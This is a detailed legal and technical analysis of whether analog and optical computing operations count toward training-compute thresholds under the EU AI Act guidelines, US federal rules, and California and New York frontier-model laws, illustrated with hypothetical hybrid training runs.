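Paragraph 125 says that "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision". An FP8 operation therefore counts the same as an FP16 or FP32 operation, but the treatment of other operations is less clear. Read alone, "all operations should be counted equally" would cover integer and analog operations too. However, the reference to "floating-point precision" suggests that the Commission was thinking only of floating-point formats, because neither an INT8 value nor a current in a wire has a floating-point precision. The paragraph is about how much weight each operation gets, so it is weak support for any view of what counts as an operation.

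The Commission's guidance makes it hard to justify discounting analog operations. If an analog multiplication counts at all, a provider could not easily argue that it should count as only half an operation because the device is noisy.

Erben and colleagues also recommend weighting operations equally regardless of numerical precision, because a model trained in FP32 performs only marginally better than one trained in FP16 with the same total FLOP. Their evidence comes from digital formats, though, and noise in an analog device can behave differently from digital rounding. Equal weighting is therefore a convenient convention for analog operations, but supported by less evidence than for digital ones.

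Number format still affects a hardware-based estimate, because halving the precision typically doubles a chip's peak speed. A provider has to use the peak speed for the format it trained in. For an analog device, the equivalent would be its speed at the converter resolution used in training, since higher resolution often slows conversion.

### The hardware-based formula

The first of the Commission's two formulas is

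C = N·L·H·U.

N here is the number of "GPUs or other hardware units" (not parameters), L is the duration of use in seconds, H is the peak theoretical performance of one unit in FLOP/second, and U is the average utilisation.

The words "other hardware units" are broad enough to include an optical processor, although the Commission probably had digital accelerators such as Google's TPUs in mind. The unit of H is harder to apply, because makers of analog and optical devices tend to advertise digital-equivalent operations per second instead. For example, if an optical device with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs processes 2.5 billion sets of inputs a second, and each set counts as two million operations, its rating is 5×10^15 operations per second. On the measure reading, that figure can serve as H. On the literal reading, H is zero, or the device isn't counted in N.

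Utilisation estimates should also account for layer size. A layer with 500 inputs and 500 outputs would fill only a quarter of this device, so utilisation could not exceed 25% while that layer ran, even if the device operated continuously.

On the measure reading, a provider that measures useful work gets the same total whatever the hardware's rating, so the lack of an official rating matters less. Erben and colleagues use model FLOP utilisation, which compares the number of tokens processed per second with the most the hardware could process for that model. If the device above does 2.5×10^15 useful operations per second, its utilisation is 50% of its 5×10^15 rating. If its maker had advertised 10^16 instead, utilisation would be 25%, and H times U would still be 2.5×10^15. But measuring useful work requires knowing the model's architecture, so the result is no longer an independent check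 on an architecture-based estimate.

The rating matters much more if the provider assumes a utilisation figure, as the European Commission does in both of its hardware-based examples. An image generator trained for 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, with a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s, comes to about 10^23 FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 50%. A language model trained for 370,000 hours on H100 chips comes to 6.5×10^23 FLOP at the same assumed utilisation. For DeepSeek-V3, assuming 50% would give 7.6×10^24 FLOP, about 2.3 times the architecture-based estimate.

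### A hybrid run counted both ways

A hypothetical training run uses 2,000 GPUs, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and 400 optical units, each rated at 5×10^15 operations per second. Both groups run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 50% utilisation.

GPUs: 2,000 × 8.64×10^6 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8.64×10^24
Optical units: 400 × 8.64×10^6 × 5×10^15 × 0.5 = 8.64×10^24

The GPUs alone stay below the EU threshold, but the GPUs and optical units together reach 1.73×10^25. The model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 28.8 trillion tokens, so the architecture-based estimate is 6 × 10^11 × 2.88×10^13, which is also 1.73×10^25. The inputs are chosen to make the two figures match. The optical units do half the work, which could be the whole forward pass and half of the step that passes errors back.

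For a run with several kinds of hardware, the Commission tells providers to use an average for H, weighted by the number of units of each type. In this example, the average is about 1.67×10^15 across 2,400 units, and the formula again gives 1.73×10^25. Setting the optical rating to zero halves both the average and the total.

Averaging can give the wrong total when utilisation differs between the groups. If the GPUs ran at 30% and the optical units at 70%, the true total would still be 1.73×10^25. But because most of the units are GPUs, the average utilisation per unit would be only 36.7%, and the formula would give 1.27×10^25. The true total is 36% higher than that, which is outside the permitted margin. The provider can avoid the error by applying the formula to each type of hardware separately and adding the results, much as the Commission suggests for periods with different numbers of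 units.

The 30% margin affects the figures as follows:

| What the provider counts | Estimate | Range at ±30% | Estimate above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs only | 8.64×10^24 | 6.0×10^24 to 1.12×10^25 | No |
| GPUs and optical units | 1.73×10^25 | 1.21×10^25 to 2.25×10^25 | Yes |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 1.73×10^25 | 1.21×10^25 to 2.25×10^25 | Yes |

The range around the lower figure includes the threshold, since a 16% error would be enough to cross it. The provider would not have to notify the Commission for that reason alone, because the guidelines refer to the estimated value, not the top of its range. But it would have to watch its compute use closely, because a small extension of the run could mean that it has to notify.

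The 30% margin is too small to cover leaving out the optical units, whose work equals 100% of the reported figure, more than three times the permitted error. The full total stays within 30% of the reported one only if the uncounted share of a run is no more than about 23%. Leaving out analog hardware that did the whole forward pass, a third of the work, would exceed that limit. Even a smaller omission would be hard to defend if the provider believed that the work counted, since the estimate must reflect the provider's best judgement.

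The size of the estimate also matters after notification, because the European Commission considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold when a provider argues that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

At either figure, the hypothetical model would have the ordinary duties of a general-purpose model. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. On the literal reading, a model trained entirely on optical hardware would fall below that compute threshold. But the Commission treats the threshold as indicative, and a model below it can still qualify if it is unusually general and capable.

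### Why the architecture-based estimate leaves out the hardware

The second formula is the 6ND rule in the Commission's notation,

C ≈ 6PD,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The Commission offers it for "some dense large language models". For other neural networks, it gives a more general version, the number of full passes during training multiplied by the number of operations in each, where a full pass is one forward and one backward pass.

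The sizes of the matrix products in a pass depend only on the model and the data, so the formula has no term for the hardware. For the invented run, it gives 1.73×10^25 whether GPUs do all the products or optical units do half of them. To get the literal count, the provider would have to work out which products the optical units handled and subtract them, leaving 3PD, but the guidelines don't include this step.

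The European Commission presents the two formulas as alternative ways to estimate the same quantity and lets providers choose between them, which makes sense only if the formulas normally agree. A hardware-based estimate that left out the optical units would be half the architecture-based one, so the provider's choice of method would determine whether it had to notify the Commission. Including the optical units removes this conflict, which is a good argument for the measure reading.

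The Commission's reason for using training compute supports the same conclusion. Compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in a single figure, and neither number depends on the hardware. The Commission gives this reason when discussing the 10^23 criterion, but it applies equally well to the higher threshold.

Counting the optical work fits the guidelines better than the literal reading does, but there are two fair objections. The architecture-based approach estimates the "number of operations performed", and an optical device arguably performs none. The Commission also had little reason to consider a case in which the two methods give different results for this reason. These objections would carry weight in court, where the Act's definition of a floating-point operation would matter more than the guidelines.

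A footnote restricts the 6PD formula to large models, so that attention adds little to the total compute. It defines a model as large if its number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. Nearly every language model meets this definition as written, because one twelfth of even a 120,000-token context is only 10,000. The Commission presumably meant the model's width, which determines attention's share of the compute. Erben and colleagues calculated how much the formula omits for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens. The formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06×10^25, a difference they report as about 6%.

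The simple formula is also less accurate when training involves more or less than one full pass per token. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on it, so counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the search, because it produces training examples that depend on the model's current state and are used directly to update it. They reduce the coefficient from six to four for frozen weights, which stay fixed while other parts of the model learn. Frozen weights would suit an optical device that is slow to reprogram, because it could compute both remaining products, one for the forward pass and one for passing errors back.

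In each of these cases, a provider can still count passes and adjust the number of operations. A provider cannot do this for physical systems that learn by settling into a stable state, because their training has no forward and backward passes in the usual sense. The Commission says only that "essentially all" general-purpose models today train through such passes. The provider of a model that does not would have to use the hardware-based formula, where H might have no clear value either.

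### Which method to trust

Erben and colleagues mainly recommend hardware-based estimates for regulation. They consider these estimates simple to make and valid for any training technique, and a provider can report them without revealing the model's design. Cloud companies may also be able to confirm how many chips a customer used and for how long. Architecture-based estimates require details about the model and data that developers often keep secret.

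These advantages are smaller for a hybrid run. The calculation is simple when a datasheet gives peak speed in FLOP/s, but an optical unit's operations must first be converted to digital equivalents, and someone has to decide how. A cloud company could confirm that 400 optical units ran for 100 days without knowing how much computation they performed. The architecture-based estimate avoids both problems for an ordinary language model, so it is the better choice for a hybrid run if the regulator can see the parameter and token counts.

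The study also proposes that providers report both estimates and that the regulator use their mean. The main text specifies the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two, while the annex specifies the harmonic mean, twice the product divided by the sum. The study does not explain this discrepancy. The harmonic mean is never higher than the geometric mean, so it favours the provider.

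Suppose the provider of the invented model reports 8.64×10^24 from its GPUs and 1.73×10^25 from the architecture. The harmonic mean is about 1.15×10^25 and the geometric mean about 1.22×10^25, both above the 10^25 threshold. For a model of this size, the harmonic mean would fall below the threshold if the GPUs did less than about 41% of the work, and the geometric mean if they did less than about 33%. If optical hardware did all the work and the literal hardware-based count were zero, both means would also be zero.

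Averaging makes sense when two methods measure the same thing with different errors. In the hybrid case, most of the gap arises because the methods count different things, so the mean would only be a midpoint between two legal positions. The regulator would need to decide whether optical operations count before averaging the estimates.

Comparing the two estimates might not reveal the problem. Erben and colleagues examined 23 pairs of estimates for real models in Epoch AI's database and found that the methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Earlier work they cite found differences of up to a factor of two. The invented run's two estimates differ by a factor of exactly two, so a regulator could easily mistake the gap for ordinary measurement error. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance.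 A hybrid run would reach that level only if more than 90% of its work went uncounted.

The same comparison shows that the Commission's 30% margin is fairly demanding. If two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 and the true value is their geometric mean, each is off by a factor of about 1.18, which is within the margin. If they differ by a factor of two, each is off by a factor of about 1.41, and the lower estimate falls outside the margin. Providers have better data about their own models than outside researchers do, so they should be able to produce more accurate estimates than these public ones. The Commission did not adopt the proposal to make two estimates and take their mean, and its guidelines require only one method.

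### No sign of a revision in 2026

The Commission has committed to reviewing the guidelines when experience, court rulings or changes in technology make it necessary, and it can amend or withdraw them. The law firm Orrick also expected further changes in its *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), which compares the final text with the consultation draft. The criterion for general-purpose models had already risen from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP during the consultation.

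The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) announced the guidelines' publication on 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), another law firm's update, dates them to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. It describes the same 10^23 criterion, so the later dates are probably mistakes rather than evidence of a new version. The AI Office has also published answers to frequently asked questions, which cover how compute thresholds relate to systemic risk, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The answers supplement the guidelines and do not appear to change the annex.

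The July 2025 annex appears to be current as of 5 December 2026. The Commission could add a rule for hardware without a FLOP/s rating by amending the guidelines, without new legislation. Providers would then know what the Commission expects, but the Court of Justice could still find that the rule conflicts with the definition in Article 3(67).

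## The 2023 US executive order and the Commerce Department's draft rule

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, based a federal reporting requirement on training compute. Its threshold expressly included integer operations, which the EU definition, read literally, excludes. In 2024 the Commerce Department drafted a reporting rule with looser wording that could also cover analog and optical operations. In January 2025 it issued an export rule with a counting method that appears not to depend on the hardware. None of the three texts is in force, but California and New York reuse the order's wording, and the two Commerce rules are the closest US officials have come to defining an operation.

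### The tests in section 4.2(b)

Section 4.2(a) of the order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, which look for dangerous behaviour. Anyone who acquired or built a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

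Section 4.2(b) told the Secretary to define which models and clusters these duties covered. Until then, they applied to:

- any model whose training used a quantity of computing power above 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations"
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 such operations
- any cluster of machines in a single data centre, with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 such operations per second for training AI.

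A cluster of that size running at its maximum would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Section 4.2(c) combined the two general tests, telling the Secretary to propose a rule that would require US cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of that size. If analog operations did not count, a hybrid training run could fall outside that rule because either the run or the cluster was below its threshold.

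Non-digital hardware could matter much sooner for the biological threshold than for the general one. Ten of the hypothetical optical devices from the discussion of the EU guidance, each rated at 5×10^15 operations per second and running at 50% utilisation, would reach the biological threshold of 10^23 digital-equivalent operations in about 46 days. Reaching the general threshold of 10^26 in the same time would take 10,000 devices.

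The operation count also mattered more than it does in the EU, where the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Section 4.2(b) had no procedure for designating individual models. The Secretary could change the technical conditions, but until then the reporting duties appear not to have applied to models below the threshold.

### What "integer" adds

Under a literal reading of the EU definition, a model trained entirely with INT8 arithmetic could count as using zero training compute. The order avoids this loophole, which Hooker found, by counting integer operations too. The natural reading is that integer and floating-point operations add up, so a run with 6×10^25 of each exceeds the threshold.

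The order's definitions do not clearly cover analog operations. The order defines a floating-point operation in almost the same words as the EU Act, and an integer operation as one that involves only integers. A current of 5.1 microamps is neither a floating-point number nor an integer. An analog memory array multiplies using conductances and voltages that vary continuously. One could still argue that the operation as a whole involves only integers, because the array often takes in integers and, after conversion, gives back integers. But the word "only" makes that argument harder than it is under the EU Act's phrase "involving floating-point numbers".

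The list is also a reason not to count analog operations because it is closed, and lawyers often infer that a text which names some members of a group excludes the rest. The order's drafters saw that floating-point operations were not the only kind that could train a model, but they added only integer operations instead of covering every kind.

The phrase "quantity of computing power" gives the measure reading some support, since it resembles the EU's "amount of computation". But the order lacks the words "measured in", which make the EU text easier to read this way, so the literal reading is stronger for the order than for the EU Act. The Secretary's power to update the conditions also supports the literal reading, because the government could have added analog operations explicitly instead of relying on a generous interpretation.

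### From a closed list to examples

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its draft reporting rule on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have required companies to notify BIS each quarter of any training run, under way or planned within six months, that used more than 10^26 "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)".

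The draft uses "e.g.", which makes integer and floating-point operations two examples of computational operations. If BIS had wanted a closed list, it could have kept the order's wording or written "i.e." The order requires an analog multiplication to fit one of the two named kinds, while the draft only requires it to be a computational operation, which fairly describes a physical process that engineers built to multiply numbers. The draft's wording therefore favours the measure reading, because the literal reading would treat the two examples as the whole category.

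Courts sometimes interpret a general term in light of the specific ones beside it, so a judge could limit "computational operations" to operations similar to the examples. Both examples are discrete steps of digital arithmetic, so this reading could exclude analog multiplication. But a judge could also decide that the examples are similar because both perform the arithmetic used in training, in which case analog multiplication would qualify.

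BIS may not have meant to change anything. It did not explain the new wording, and its introduction to the draft described the order's biological threshold as 10^23 "computational operations", although the order says "integer or floating-point operations". BIS apparently treated the two phrases as equivalent. This weakens the claim that BIS deliberately extended the rule to new hardware, but it also suggests that the agency in charge of the order read its list of operations broadly. Section 4.2(b) let the Secretary set new technical conditions, so BIS could have widened the category.

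The draft defines training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". This definition does not require the process to be digital, so a run on optical hardware would be a training run. The definition does not determine how many operations the run contains, and the draft does not define "computing power" or "computational operation".

The draft may be narrower than the order in one respect, because it counts the operations in a training run, while the order counts the computing power used to train a model. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model on GPUs with 9×10^25 operations and then fine-tunes it on optical hardware with 3×10^25. The model's total is 1.2×10^26, but if the two stages are separate runs, neither exceeds the threshold. The draft's definition covers techniques from both pre-training and fine-tuning but does not specify whether they form one run.

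BIS asked for comments on its thresholds. Respondents included the technology trade groups CCIA (2024) and SIIA (2024) and the think tank Center for Data Innovation (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to the burden of quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. It is unclear whether any commenter mentioned analog or optical hardware.

### Counting an analog multiply-accumulate

Under a note in the draft rule, companies would count one multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C, as two operations, "consistent with industry conventions". The formula fits an analog memory array well because, at each crossing, A is the device's conductance, B is the voltage across it, C is the current already in the output wire, and D is the current after the device adds its own. Each device therefore accounts for two operations per use of the array, the same as in the digital-equivalent count.

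The match depends on each device holding one weight, and often it doesn't. A hypothetical array might feed in 8-bit inputs one bit at a time over eight steps, split each weight's digits between two devices, and double the devices to four to represent negative weights. One multiply-accumulate in the neural network would then take four devices and eight steps, or 32 physical multiply-accumulates. Counting all of them gives 64 operations instead of two, so a run of 10^25 digital-equivalent operations would count as 3.2×10^26.

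The better interpretation is to count the multiply-accumulates in the neural network's calculation, regardless of how the device carries them out. This is already the practice for digital chips, which build each multiplication from many single-bit operations that nobody counts. The draft rule also refers to a multiply-accumulate "computation", a word that more naturally describes the result the machine has to produce than a physical event inside it.

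The two-operation rule does not resolve the ambiguity over optical Fourier transforms, because it does not specify a digital method for comparison.

### The theoretical maximum of an optical cluster

The draft also revised the test for clusters. It raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines share one data centre. The cluster had to have a "theoretical maximum" above 10^20 computational operations per second for AI training, "without sparsity". That phrase excludes the higher speeds chipmakers often advertise for matrices with many zeros, which the chip can skip. The exclusion would make little difference to an ordinary analog array, where a weight of zero still takes up a crossing.

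A digital chip's theoretical maximum is the number of operations it can do in one clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. An optical device may have no clock in its light path, and its parts may have different maximum speeds. For example, the lenses or waveguides might handle ten billion sets of inputs a second while the converters can supply and read only 2.5 billion. The draft rule does not specify which limit to use.

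The choice can determine whether a company has to report. A hypothetical cluster might have 40,000 GPUs, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, and 10,000 optical units, each with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs.

| What sets the optical rating | GPUs | Optical units | Total per second | Above 10^20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical units not counted | 4×10^19 | 0 | 4×10^19 | No |
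| Speed of the converters | 4×10^19 | 5×10^19 | 9×10^19 | No |
| Speed of the optics alone | 4×10^19 | 2×10^20 | 2.4×10^20 | Yes |

The converter limit is the closer equivalent of a GPU's peak speed, although a final rule should have said so. A company could argue that this limit applies because the maximum must be one "for AI training", and the unit cannot train a model on inputs it never receives. BIS could reply that a GPU's peak speed also ignores delays in fetching data from memory. But a GPU can approach its peak by reusing data it has already loaded, while the optical unit needs a new conversion for every set of inputs.

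### The weight control in the January 2025 export rule

The most detailed US text on counting operations is in an export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. Under entry 4E091 of the export control list, an exporter would have needed a licence to send abroad the unpublished weights of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations, with exceptions for certain allied countries and for models less capable than the best published one.

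A technical note to the entry defines operations as "mathematical operations" used for pre-training and any later training. It does not limit them to integers or floating-point numbers. The count should include the operations needed for every forward and backward step, "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations".

The note then derives the 6ND rule for a single-layer model. It gives the forward pass as N multiply-accumulates, one for each weight, or "(assuming floating point arithmetic) 2N FLOP". The bracketed words suggest that the number of multiply-accumulates depends on the layer's size, and that floating-point arithmetic determines the unit's name.

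The example even includes operations that the machine could skip. Half of the backward pass normally goes to sending errors back to the previous layer, but a one-layer model has no previous layer, so training it needs only 4ND operations, not the 6ND given in the note. BIS evidently applied a standard formula to the model and the data without considering which operations a particular machine would perform. An exporter using the same formula would get the same total for a hybrid run as for a digital one.

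This is the strongest support for the measure reading in the US texts, but it is not conclusive. BIS may have added the phrase about implementation for a narrower reason, such as to stop exporters from adjusting the count for inefficient hardware. It also believed that training above 10^26 operations was "not possible" without advanced computing chips, so it probably was not considering optical training.

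The rule's control on chips covered integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units", but its definition of operations for model weights had no such limit to digital hardware. This suggests that the weight control applied regardless of hardware, or at least that BIS knew how to write a digital limit when it wanted one. The stated purpose is also consistent with this reading, since BIS treated the number of operations as a proxy for a model's performance.

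The count could also include operations from other models. If more than 10% of a model's training operations involved unpublished data from a single data-generating model, the exporter had to add the operations that produced the data. If that model's weights were unpublished too, the exporter also had to add the operations that trained it. For example, a company might train a private model of 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6×10^25 operations. It then runs the model on analog chips to write 15 trillion tokens, which takes 1.5×10^25 digital-equivalent operations, and trains a new model on them using another 3×10^25. The total is 1.05×10^26, just above the threshold, but would be 9×10^25 without the analog operations.

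The control applied to weights produced outside the United States only if the facility that produced them used chips or computers on a list of controlled items. A foreign model trained entirely on uncontrolled optical hardware could have exceeded 10^26 operations and still fallen outside the rule. A hybrid run that used controlled GPUs for its digital part would normally have been covered, and further training on other hardware would not have removed the control on the model.

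### What became of the three texts

President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Under the order, BIS had sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In the Federal Register notice that September, BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

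BIS appears never to have finalized or formally withdrawn the draft rule, and FR Tracker (2024), a website that follows federal rulemaking, still lists it as a proposal. The draft was meant to carry out section 4.2(a) of the executive order, which Trump has since revoked. But it relied partly on the Defense Production Act, which the revocation did not affect, so the government may still have the power to collect similar information.

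The export rule took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it, including the licence requirement for model weights. Shortly before the May deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) lists it as defunct. Exporters therefore never had to apply the counting note, which is now only evidence of how a US agency approached the problem.

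The term "computational operations" also appears in a separate U.S. Department of the Treasury rule on American investment in foreign technology companies, which took effect on 2 January 2025. According to the National Law Review, investors must notify the Treasury of certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10^23 operations. LexBlog reports that the rule prohibits deals above 10^25, or above 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequence data. An American investor in a Chinese company that trains models on optical hardware could therefore have to work out how to count optical operations at a thousandth of the order's general threshold.

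## California and New York: state laws that reuse the 10^26 figure

California and New York both set their thresholds at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the phrase used in the revoked executive order. The literal reading is therefore stronger in both states than in the EU. Neither state has a procedure for designating a model that falls below the threshold. New York first enacted a broader phrase that could have covered analog and optical work, but replaced it three months later with California's definition.

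### The models SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. AGORA's copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with a "quantity of computing power" above 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Foundation models train on broad data, produce general output and can adapt to many tasks. The act defines an AI model as any "engineered or machine-based system" that infers outputs from its input, so a model that runs partly on light can qualify unless its operation count excludes it.

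SB 53 does not define either kind of operation, although the executive order defined both. A court would probably start from the ordinary or technical meaning of the words, which favours the literal reading. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a policy memo, describes operations as calculations that digital computers perform in binary, and compares compute to the number of times the beads on an abacus move. Most lawmakers probably think of operations in a similar way, which is a poor fit for a current in a wire.

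The missing definitions also slightly support the measure reading, because California has no rule that an integer operation must involve only integers. But the list of operations still doesn't extend to other kinds. Its wording probably reflects copying more than a decision about hardware, since a California Assembly analysis shows that the state's vetoed SB 1047 used the same phrase.

### Later training and planned training

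Under SB 53, a model's total computing power includes "computing for the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. This avoids the doubt in the Commerce Department's draft rule about whether pre-training and fine-tuning are one run. In the earlier example, a model used 9×10^25 operations of pre-training on GPUs and 3×10^25 of fine-tuning on optical hardware, and both stages count toward one total. That total is 1.2×10^26 on the measure reading, so the model is covered. The literal reading leaves out the optical operations, so the total stays at 9×10^25, below the threshold.

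The word "computing" in this clause gives some support to the measure reading, because a developer that omits optical fine-tuning arguably leaves out computing that the act requires it to include. The counterargument is that the clause lists stages of training and does not change the unit of measurement.

Reinforcement learning may raise the issue before pre-training does. The model has to generate many attempts at a task before the developer can reward the good ones, and generating them is the kind of work that commercial analog chips are built for. Suppose a model with 200 billion parameters pre-trains on 60 trillion tokens, writes 80 trillion tokens of attempts on analog chips, and then trains on a tenth of them on GPUs:

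- pre-training: 7.2×10^25 operations
- generating attempts: 3.2×10^25 digital-equivalent operations
- training on the selected attempts: 9.6×10^24 operations.

The total is about 1.14×10^26 operations, but only 8.2×10^25 without the analog work. SB 53 does not specify whether generating attempts is part of reinforcement learning, but the training could not happen without those attempts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a developer uses on the way to the final system, to close loopholes, but a court need not follow this accounting advice.

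The act also covers unfinished models. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company can therefore have duties from the start of a run, and the two readings can give different start dates. If a company plans a run of 1.5×10^26 digital-equivalent operations with half the work on optical units, it intends to exceed the threshold on the measure reading, but on the literal reading it intends to use only 7.5×10^25 operations. If the optical units then failed a fifth of the way through and GPUs took over the remaining work, the digital count would reach 1.35×10^26. The company would become a frontier developer on the literal reading too, once it decided to finish the run that way.

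A company apparently counts as a frontier developer only if it uses the required computing power itself. If a company takes another firm's model, trained with 9.5×10^25 operations, and fine-tunes it with 10^25 more, the result is a frontier model. But the company has used only 10^25 operations, so it does not seem to be a frontier developer, whatever hardware it used.

### The revenue test

SB 53 places heavier duties on large frontier developers, defined as those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a model, and must report critical safety incidents,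 normally within 15 days.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). A start-up that trained a very large model on its own optical machines might therefore cross the threshold and face only the lighter duties, without those penalties. An established company would probably already be a large frontier developer because of its other models. For that company, the literal reading would mainly exempt the hybrid model from the required framework and reports. The company could still report incidents voluntarily, which California encourages for models below the threshold.

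### Is a conductance a model weight?

SB 53 and the amended New York law both define a model weight as a "numerical parameter" that training adjusts and that helps to turn a frontier model's inputs into outputs. The threshold does not use this term, but other provisions that apply to covered models do. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights, and unauthorised access to a model's weights is a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury.

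In the small analog array described at the start, a conductance of 30 microsiemens represented the weight 3. Digital memory also stores weights as physical properties, often electric charge, and those weights are still numerical parameters. Digital memory normally returns exactly the same number each time, while measurements of a conductance might give 3.0 and then 3.1. The definition does not require an exact value, so a conductance adjusted by training, or at least the number it represents, should qualify as a numerical parameter.

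In an optical device that makes light beams interfere, a phase helps set how two beams combine. A single entry in the weight matrix can depend on several phases, so a phase is not necessarily a weight in the sense of a matrix entry. It still fits the statutory definition if training adjusts it, because it helps determine the output. A fixed piece of glass that scatters light does not fit, because training leaves it unchanged.

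Excluding physical weights would be odd, because stealing an analog chip that held the only copy of a frontier model's weights would not count as gaining access to model weights. Including them does not help to count operations, though, since a numerical parameter can take part in a process that is neither an integer nor a floating-point operation.

### New York's two definitions

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. That version, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)" with compute costing more than $100 million. The quoted phrase is identical to the one in the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule, so the measure reading was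 again the stronger one.

Hochul had made her signature conditional on further changes, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill passed the Senate in January and the Assembly on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). The bill replaced the whole article. Its new definition matches California's and refers only to "integer or floating-point operations" (New York State Senate, 2026). The amendment also dropped the cost test, added California's $500 million revenue test for large developers, and set the law to take effect on 1 January 2027.

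Summaries of these laws are unreliable on wording. Gluck's chart attributes New York's old phrase, with "e.g.", to SB 53. The National Law Review says the amended New York law still uses "computational operations" and the $100 million cost test. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a consultation page, confirms that SB 53 has no "e.g." None of the three enacted definitions uses "i.e."

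The change matters most for a hybrid run whose digital part is below the threshold. Take a run of 2×10^26 digital-equivalent operations in which analog hardware does the forward pass and passes errors back, leaving a third of the work on GPUs:

| New York text | If analog work counts | If only digital work counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2×10^26; covered if compute cost exceeds $100 million | 6.7×10^25; not covered |
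| March 2026 | 2×10^26; covered | 6.7×10^25; not covered |

The March amendment probably takes this model outside the law's scope, because its wording favours leaving out the analog work, which the December wording favoured counting. The amendment also dropped a condition for coverage that the model might not have met, but that change probably isn't enough to keep the model covered.

That condition, the cost test, would have raised the same counting problem in dollars. Developers would have had to value the compute in the final training run at average published US cloud prices, and an experimental analog machine may have no published price. Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024 that renting compute for 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. At that price, the equivalent digital run would cost $140 million and meet the cost test, but the GPUs' third of the work would cost only about $47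 million. A developer could have accepted that its analog operations counted and still argued that, without a published price, their compute cost was zero.

The amendment also removed a second way for a model to be covered. The December text covered a model made by knowledge distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, if the larger model was a frontier model and the smaller one's compute cost more than $5 million. At the same rental price, $5 million buys about 7×10^24 operations. A distilled model trained on optical hardware could have been covered without anyone counting its operations, although its developer would still have needed a price for the optical work.

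### Was the narrowing deliberate?

Nothing suggests that New York meant to exclude analog or optical computing. The amendment's ten legislative findings concern innovation, transparency and catastrophic risk, and none mentions operations or hardware. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's signing memo, which calls the agreed changes "certain clarifications" and mentions published safety frameworks and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

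Alignment with California is a more likely explanation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that negotiators replaced much of the text with California's and matched California's rules on which models the law covers. Gluck, a specialist, quoted the broader phrase when comparing the two laws in January 2026 but still considered their scope identical, so legislators could have missed the difference too.

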